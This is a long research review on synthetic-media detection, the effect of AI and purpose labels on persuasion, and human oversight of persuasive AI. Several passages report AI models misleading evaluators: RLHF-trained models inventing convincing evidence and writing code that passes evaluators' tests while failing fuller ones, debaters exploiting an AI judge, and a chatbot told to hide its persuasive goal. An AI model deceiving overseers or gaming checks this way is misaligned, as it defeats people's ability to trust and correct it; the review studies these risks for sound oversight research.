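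An attacker may also be able to tamper with an explanation. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, studied heatmaps that show which parts of a recording influenced a detector. They could distort the heatmap without changing the verdict by altering the recording in ways designed to be inaudible. An employee who saw a distorted heatmap highlighting an irrelevant part of a call might dismiss a correct warning.

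### Judging first and learning from feedback

Researchers often ask people to give an answer before they see the detector's verdict, so that they think about the item themselves. Participants in both *PITCH* and Groh and colleagues' experiment judged first, and they still rejected some correct verdicts. Committing to an answer might make people more reluctant to change it, but neither experiment tested this by including a group that saw the verdict from the start.

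Seeing a verdict does not seem to teach people what to look for, either. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, reanalyzed the same video data using seven features, such as blur, darkness and a flickering face. They scored each estimate as

1 − (truth − estimate)²

where the truth is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real video. Someone who gives a fake a 70% chance of being fake scores 0.91. The researchers then calculated how much an ideal judge who knew only the participants' answers would gain from also learning whether a video had a certain feature. A large gain means that the participants had made little use of that clue.

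Participants underused the flickering face more than any other clue, while the model underused it least. After participants saw the model's verdicts, their answers reflected this clue somewhat more, but still much less than the model's did. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations might direct people's attention to such clues, but did not test this.

Feedback could be more useful because it lets people discover when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 370 results. Only ten of these studies included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The table compares people using AI with either people or AI alone, whichever did better, so a positive g means synergy.

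| Conditions | Number of results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All results without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human-AI combination did clearly worse than the better partner alone. With feedback, the combination may have done better than either partner, but the interval includes zero. One possible reason for the difference is that people can only learn which explanations to believe if they find out whether the AI was right.

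None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may simply have used easier tasks or better-matched partners. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other differences between studies, one at a time. In three studies with more detailed data, people learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful information to learn from. Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt. A bank employee who finds out weeks later that a caller was a fraud may no longer remember how the voice sounded or why the detector's warning seemed wrong.

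## Does knowing that a message is synthetic make it less persuasive?

Knowing that AI wrote an argument usually makes little difference to how much it persuades people. Knowing that the AI was instructed to change their minds can matter much more. In one 2026 experiment, that knowledge halved a chatbot's influence. Warnings about fake videos and images also help, but a fake can still influence viewers who believe the warning.

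Correctly identifying a message as synthetic protects people only if it changes what they think or do. For a warning label to work, people have to notice it, believe it and then give the message less weight. In experiments with written messages and chatbots, nearly everyone notices and believes the label, partly because researchers make it hard to miss, but people tend not to give the message less weight.

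### How persuasive is current AI?

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a particular position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, those who talked with a model that tried to persuade them of the position agreed with it 9.4 points more than a control group did. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would raise this difference to 15.9 points.

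Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, but when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all models and instructions, 81% of claims were accurate. The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

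A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Relative to a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made its messages about as short and slow as the debaters', so the advantage probably came from how much information the AI could provide. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

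The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, so the project can't show whether knowing would have made them harder to persuade. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Someone who knows they are talking to a machine would therefore find it hard to reject its false claims while accepting its true ones.

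### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of labels on text. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message in favor of a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms, choosing these issues because few people had firm views on them. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, according to the study's 2025 preprint, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

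Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. The table shows how much the AI label changed the message's effect.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label vs. no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label vs. human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label vs. no label, without those who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
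| AI label vs. human label, without those who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The first row is the best guide to what a labeling rule would do, because under most proposals human writing would carry no label. Its interval suggests that the AI label reduced the message's effect by at most about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

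The result in the last row does less to rule out a real preference for human experts. Older participants did show such a preference, with the AI label 3.1 points less effective than the human label.

The label gave many readers new information. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. It is therefore hard to explain the label's lack of effect by assuming everyone already knew AI had written the message.

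An AI label might reduce persuasion more in other settings. In this experiment, the label described the model as an expert, which could have offset some distrust, and the messages relied on evidence that readers might find convincing whoever presented it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers might penalize AI more for personal or emotional appeals.

Some studies have found that messages are less persuasive when people think AI produced them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes research in which an "AI-written" label weakened texts that corrected false health claims, though strong arguments partly made up for this. In another study it describes, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking with a person. A 2025 study of conspiracy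 beliefs by Boissin and colleagues, cited by Gallegos and colleagues, found no significant difference. Knowing that a message is synthetic may therefore make it less persuasive in some settings, but the effect is probably small for factual arguments about policy.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label about purpose as well as one about origin. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so that there would be a substantial effect for a label to reduce. The chatbot ran on a GPT-5.6 model and used the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the 2025 study, along with an instruction to hide its goal.

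One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same card with extra information, including the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions and a statement that it would not admit to persuading them. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support (points out of 100) |
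|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had practically no effect, although 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether they could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and they could, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant difference. The label also gave participants almost no new information, since 98% or 99% of every group said afterward that they had talked with an AI. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

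Disclosing the purpose cut the effect roughly in half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research that people become more critical when they recognize an attempt to persuade them and the tactics behind it. A conversation full of facts may seem like neutral help until someone points out that the facts all serve one side. Participants who knew the purpose said they argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

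These answers fit the theory but do not prove it, because participants gave them after rating the policy a second time. Some may have resisted the chatbot first and then described themselves as critical. The disclosure also combined several pieces of information. Learning that the chatbot would conceal its goal may have made it seem dishonest, and that impression could have mattered more than knowing the goal. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist.

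Disclosing intent may not always work this well. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people toward sponsored products. When the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and told participants beforehand that some products would be promoted, 55.5% still chose a sponsored product. That was 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the disclosure, and the difference was not statistically significant. Shoppers may already expect a sales pitch, so the label may have added little to what they knew. The label was also much less detailed than the card in the policy experiment, which quoted the chatbot's instructions.

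Even with full disclosure, the chatbot in the policy experiment moved people by 6.3 points. That is close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in the 2026 project, though the two studies used different issues and measured the change differently. The benefit of disclosure may also shrink as people get used to such notices. But it may be larger outside a study, where people can read the notice and leave, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

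A detector can't identify a chatbot's purpose, because it has no access to the chatbot's instructions. Modzelewski and colleagues found that software designed to detect persuasion has trouble with subtle texts. Information about purpose has to come from whoever runs the chatbot, and someone running a covert campaign has good reason to withhold it.

### When a label makes false information more believable

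Labels can also change which messages people believe. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI." Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

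The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.71 points (the second figure is calculated from the published model). Participants rated accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones when there was no notice, but rated the two about equally when there was one.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible. They also suggest that people see AI as cold and lacking human expertise, which makes a careful explanation less credible. The experiment did not test these ideas directly, but the notice's effect varied with people's attitudes toward AI. For the false food posts, the notice raised credibility by 1.42 points among people with relatively few negative views of AI and by 0.69 among those with more.

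The result is surprising, and four false posts are too few to establish a general rule. Lin and Zhang had also selected false posts that people found unconvincing in a pretest, which left plenty of room for their ratings to rise. Attitudes toward AI also tend to be more favorable in China than in Western countries. Credibility also differs from persuasion, since someone can rate a post as credible without changing their mind.

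*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) reports a more uniform effect. People doubted labeled headlines, even true or human-written ones, and assumed that AI had produced the whole story by itself. The paper also points to a risk with incomplete labeling. Earlier fact-checking research found that when only some false stories were labeled "false", people believed the unlabeled ones more. If AI labels work the same way, each synthetic message that a detector misses could become slightly more convincing.

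A defense against false information needs to lower trust in false messages without changing trust in true ones, and none of these patterns does that.

### Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

Unlike a written argument, a fake recording seems to show that something happened. The best evidence on warnings about such fakes comes from video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say."

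The table shows average ratings from the second of three experiments, which had 275 participants. In a control version of the clip, background noise covered the incriminating words, and the average rating was −0.29.

| Warning before the clip | Deepfake | Real clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's influence. People who did not believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining influence. Of the 47 participants who saw either warning and accepted that the video was fake, 45% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the first experiment, the figure was 54%.

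Warnings also weakened real evidence. When the researchers falsely described the real clip as a deepfake, its average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A detector's false alarm could do the same to a genuine recording of wrongdoing. The general warning also lowered belief in the real confession, without making people significantly better at recognizing the fake one.

The fictional setting may have exaggerated the video's remaining influence. Participants knew that Carter was fictional, and some may have treated the video as part of his story, much as film viewers accept that a character committed a crime shown on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

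Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. Their deepfake showed a woman accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced its influence, but people who saw the warning still thought the politician guiltier than those who never saw the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the effect the video had with the flattering introduction and no warning.

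Part of this remaining influence may be reasonable, because the warning described the content as "likely to be false," which leaves some chance that it was true. Spearing and colleagues also suggest that viewers who reject the accusation have no idea who was driving, so they may keep using the discredited explanation for lack of a better one. If so, a warning would work better together with the correct facts, such as the correction that New Hampshire voters received after the robocall.

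AI labels can also reduce belief in claims made with fake images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the posts in either experiment.

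These experiments suggest that labels about origin have more effect when the recording or image is itself the evidence. They tested pictures and video, so they don't show how well a warning would work for a cloned voice on the phone.

### When should the origin of a message matter?

Some people might welcome the finding that labeling an argument as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive. A sound argument remains sound when a machine writes it, so a reader who rejects it because of its source makes a mistake.

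The reply is that many messages persuade because of who seems to be speaking. One way to see the difference is to ask how strongly a message supports a claim:

strength of evidence = p(message | claim is true) / p(message | claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the message is equally likely whether its claim is true or false, so it should change nobody's mind. Suppose a parent gets a call in which their daughter says that she has been arrested and needs money. Before the call, the parent would have put the chance of that at one in 1,000. If the daughter would make such a call half the time when she was in trouble and only once in 100,000 times when she wasn't, the ratio is 50,000. Hearing her real voice should raise the parent's estimate from 0.1% to about 98%. A scammer with a clone of her voice would make the same call whether or not she was in trouble, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate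 should stay at 0.1%.

The origin of the voice is therefore decisive for the parent. The origin of a policy argument matters far less to a reader who can check its evidence, because the evidence is the same whoever presents it.

Many messages fall between these two cases, because people rarely check every claim in a conversation. They have to rely on the source, so it is reasonable for them to consider how often it is wrong. An AI label is a poor guide to accuracy, because some models in the 2026 persuasion project made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones. A label about reliability might be more useful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a medical experiment in which people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasized how often the AI was wrong instead of how often it was right.

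The same ratio gives a reason to care about intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for whichever policy the researchers assigned to it, so its support for a policy was no evidence that the policy was good. The assignment also favored leaving out opposing facts. A reader who knows this can still learn from the facts the chatbot presents but should expect that others are missing.

A larger drop in persuasion isn't always better. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the disclosure could have led them to dismiss accurate information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments and other institutions might also want to use chatbots to inform people, and that disclosing their intent could damage their reputation and weaken their message.

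## What does this imply for people who must oversee persuasive AI outputs?

A person with the final say over an AI's output adds little protection if they can only read it and decide whether it sounds right. They add more when they can quickly check it against evidence that the AI did not write. The detection studies suggest this only indirectly, because they were mostly about identifying who made a message. An overseer, such as a health official who approves a chatbot's answers about flu shots, already knows that an AI wrote them and has to judge whether they are right.

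### The argument from detection to oversight

The detection research supports three premises:

1. People judge synthetic speech and text poorly.
2. A machine's help makes people more accurate but usually leaves them behind the machine.
3. People can barely tell the machine's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

If all three hold, letting a person decide gives less accurate results than letting the machine decide. The person may still stop some errors. Listeners in the *PITCH* trial stopped many of the software's wrong verdicts, but for each one they also rejected about 1.8 right ones. Giving them the final say would have been worthwhile only if stopping a wrong verdict mattered at least 1.8 times as much as losing a right one.

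The premises also have exceptions. Russell's five expert readers were very accurate, and people did much better than the average detector on home videos.

### What changes when the overseer knows the source

Poor results in detection don't prove that people will be poor overseers, because noticing odd breathing or overused words doesn't help anyone decide whether a medical claim is true. People could do better at judging claims than at detection, since they may know the subject and can often look something up.

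Overseers could also do worse than participants in detection experiments. An experimenter knows which clips are synthetic and can tell participants how they did. If a chatbot advises a town to close a school, nobody may ever establish whether the advice was good. The official who approved it then can't learn from any mistake, and nobody can calculate the official's error rate.

The AI may also have learned from ratings by people like the overseer. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If raters approve of some wrong answers because they are convincing, this training can make the model better at producing wrong answers that sound convincing.

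### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer. Students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

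For the questions, the researchers tried two training signals, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, similar to the way the students checked programs.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Wrong judgments, before and after |
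|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at either task. If the share of correct outputs stayed exactly the same, almost all of the extra approvals in the last two rows went to wrong outputs. In the first row, readers approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and did worse than someone guessing between the two options.

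After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

These numbers don't apply to current chatbots, because the models were small and the time limits were short. But the problem came from the reward, not from training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This fix only works if someone knows the correct answers, and overseers often don't.

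Researchers have since looked for better training signals, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The research review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2026 experiments that used debates for training. One raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses. The other reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

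### Confidence without accuracy

Newer studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming, suggest that overseers often don't realize when they have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an agent that sometimes produced defective code with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

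A clearer display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The agents were not trying to persuade anyone, so the results show only that overseers can miss errors even without a persuasive argument.

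### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

The experiment closest to everyday oversight of AI text comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters got 75.1% right and a majority vote of raters got 80.6%.

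The second AI's confidence was a good guide to when it might be wrong. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the vote for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people with the 280 difficult sentences. Separate groups saw different parts of its work:

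- Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations reached 73.3%, and no other version helped significantly.
- When the AI's verdict was right, quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86%.
- When the verdict was wrong, raters with only the quotations did about as well as unaided raters (64.0% and 61.5%). Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters, although the researchers had warned them in several places that the AI could be wrong.

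An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warned that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. If they receive evidence without a verdict, they still have to reach a conclusion themselves.

When raters who saw the selected quotations judged the difficult sentences, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since more experienced raters later reached 90.3% without help. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. An organization that gives its reviewers an assistant should therefore keep testing whether they still need it.

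*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports another fact-checking experiment, in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. A confident AI can therefore make people check less without helping them use its advice better.

### When checking works

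Oversight worked much better in a study of debt cases. Courts in Los Angeles review thousands of requests for default judgments, in which a creditor wins because the defendant didn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) presents an assistant that checks whether a case file meets each legal requirement. It gives a verdict and an explanation, with links to quotations in the file.

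The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Those with it judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about a quarter less time. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students using it caught most of its mistakes and slightly outperformed it on six of the seven requirements, though these differences were not statistically significant.

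The result is weaker for the errors that matter most, which are failures to catch unmet requirements. Based on the published rates, students with the assistant caught about 75 of 89 unmet requirements, and those without it caught about 67. Six of the eight extra catches involved a single requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than in the original complaint. Much of the overall improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid cases.

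Still, the students saw the AI's verdicts and did not simply follow them, probably because they could check a claim about a date or an address in seconds by reading the quoted line. The software also discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the file, which prevents the kind of invented evidence that misled Wen's readers. This check doesn't prevent selective quotation, because an authentic quotation can still leave out the next sentence.

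Few persuasive messages are this easy to check. A chatbot that argues for a housing policy may quote every source correctly but omit the best evidence on the other side, and a reviewer would have to know what is missing to notice the omission. In a fundraising call, every statement may be true, but the caller's distressed tone may be what persuades the listener. The court study is therefore good evidence that a reviewer can check individual facts, but weak evidence that a reviewer could judge whether a message is fair.

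### Can opposing AIs help a human judge?

Debate could expose what a one-sided message leaves out. Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. All 507 participants were nonexperts, and they chose between two statements before and after the debate or questioning.

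Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

The improvement with debate is encouraging but probably overstated. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen somewhat even if the debates were useless. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people were in this group and 80 in the adviser group. With so few people, chance could explain why the debate group finished 9 points ahead, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Participants who read the debates and then discussed them in groups improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, but no further after the discussion. The rise after reading makes a real benefit more plausible, though it wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

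Other results on showing people opposing AI arguments are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The benefit was greatest for people whose views already matched the scientific consensus. When a single adviser argued against their initial position, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. But Jain's raters did no better than unaided raters when they saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They were not misled either, so they may have ignored both outputs.

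A debate also gives a judge two persuasive messages instead of one. Debate helps only if the judge can tell that the true side is easier to defend. That seems more likely when the debaters can point to checkable evidence than when they merely disagree.

### Is the assistant independent?

An assistant that shares the blind spots of the AI it checks can make oversight seem stronger than it is. Suppose that both answer yes-or-no questions and that each is wrong with probability e. If r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

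e² + r × e × (1 − e)

An AI with a 10% error rate gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. An assistant with the same error rate would endorse 10 of those wrong answers if its errors were unrelated to the AI's, 55 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, and all 100 if it were 1. The assistant is right 90% of the time in all three cases, so a buyer who knows only its accuracy can't tell which one applies.

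Panels of AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study provide some evidence for this concern. The researchers told each judge to start from a correct or an incorrect general belief about the topic. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges with a correct minority view gave it up about twice as often as judges with an incorrect one. In the mixed panels, the reverse was true. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the choice of models may not explain all of the difference.

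An AI assistant could also favor machine output for reasons unrelated to quality. It might then recommend an AI-written draft over a more accurate one by a person. Using a model from a different company might help, but overseers would need to test it on outputs of known quality to find out.

People can also fail on the same questions as an AI. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), more than 420 nonexperts and the model GPT-5-mini answered questions that tested knowledge, long-text comprehension and the ability to spot deception. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to only about 78%. Combining the answers based on confidence raised it to 69.3%.

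Deception was a particular problem because the model's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure, which worked for Jain's factual sentences, would therefore not have found the right cases. Another method split each item into smaller questions and sent some of them to people. For a conversation that might contain deception, the AI asked about the surface topic, such as gardening, but never whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who answers only the questions an assistant selects can miss an important question that it left out.

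### Teachers who corrected an AI's grades

Overseers may also treat an AI's judgment differently from a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's work already graded 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. The grade was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. Teachers could easily work out the right grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

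When the grade was too harsh, teachers' revised grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had assigned it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subjects, locations and other characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points, which is the 22% reported in the paper's summary. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

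Assuming nobody gave more than 8 points, the teachers' average grades were about 6.6 with the colleague's label and 6.4 with the AI's, so the label had a modest effect. More strikingly, teachers in both groups left about half of a three-point error uncorrected, although the answers were already marked. No group graded the work without a suggested grade, so the study can't show how much of this the suggestion caused.

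It is uncertain why the AI label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let a harsh AI's grades stand because it seemed competent and responsible. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their decisions.

The result also contrasts with the lie-detection experiments, in which people tended to reject an AI's accusations. People evidently don't have a fixed tendency to accept or resist unfavorable AI judgments, so an organization can't assume that its reviewers will err on the side of the person affected.

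### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 50 requires that people generally be told when they are talking with an AI, and that anyone who publishes a deepfake disclose that it is artificial.

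Most of the disclosure duties apply well before the oversight duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules for AI in products already covered by safety laws apply from August 2, 2028. The law firm Cobalt notes that Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026.

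The focus on automation bias is reasonable only if awareness helps people resist it, and the evidence for that is mixed. Jain's raters relied too much on wrong verdicts despite general warnings. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, more specific information about the AI's errors reduced the number of wrong suggestions people followed. Of those who received this information, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. Most people therefore noticed errors even without the information, so evidently people can notice that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing when it is.

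The two-person rule has a stronger basis, at least against false identifications. Suppose each reviewer would confirm 40% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only 16% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If their errors on false matches had a correlation of 0.3, both would confirm about 23% of the false matches. Both reviewers can see the system's proposed match, so they may well make similar mistakes. A hybrid confirmation tree avoids this influence because nobody sees the machine's answer before judging. The two-person rule covers only biometric identification, so it doesn't require a second check when an official approves a persuasive chatbot's answers.

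The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act give an overseer little help because the overseer already knows that an AI produced the message. For the public, the labeling experiments suggest that disclosure matters more for a fake recording than for an argument. The article also exempts publishers from disclosing that text on matters of public interest was written by AI if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers then depend on a reviewer who may have found the text as convincing as they do.

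*READY or Not* (2026) warns that legally required human oversight can create false confidence when reviewers are unable to perform the checks. It proposes measuring the reliability, workload and cost of a particular combination of people and AI, instead of certifying the AI alone. A company could measure reliability by adding known errors to the material its reviewers check and counting how many they catch. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who worked on the teacher study says that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

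Such tests would also fill a gap in the research. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work in this field is either theoretical or based on artificial tasks. Experiments on such tasks can show that oversight fails under certain conditions, but a regulator can't learn from them how often it fails in a real hospital, court or newsroom.

### Reasons to keep a person in charge

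Accountability is another reason, besides accuracy, to give a person the final say. A person who approves a decision can be asked to explain it and can lose their job over it, whereas an AI can't bear responsibility in this way. But a person's approval is a weak safeguard if they have only four minutes to review a long file, which is about how long lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend on each case. The court rejected none of 92 randomly selected requests for default judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if their employer gives them enough time and information to catch the errors.

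People also need someone they can appeal to. An appeal can bring in facts that neither the AI nor the first reviewer had, and the person who hears it must have the power to reverse the decision. But appeals can't replace the first review, because many people never object. Defendants respond in only about 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court, for example.

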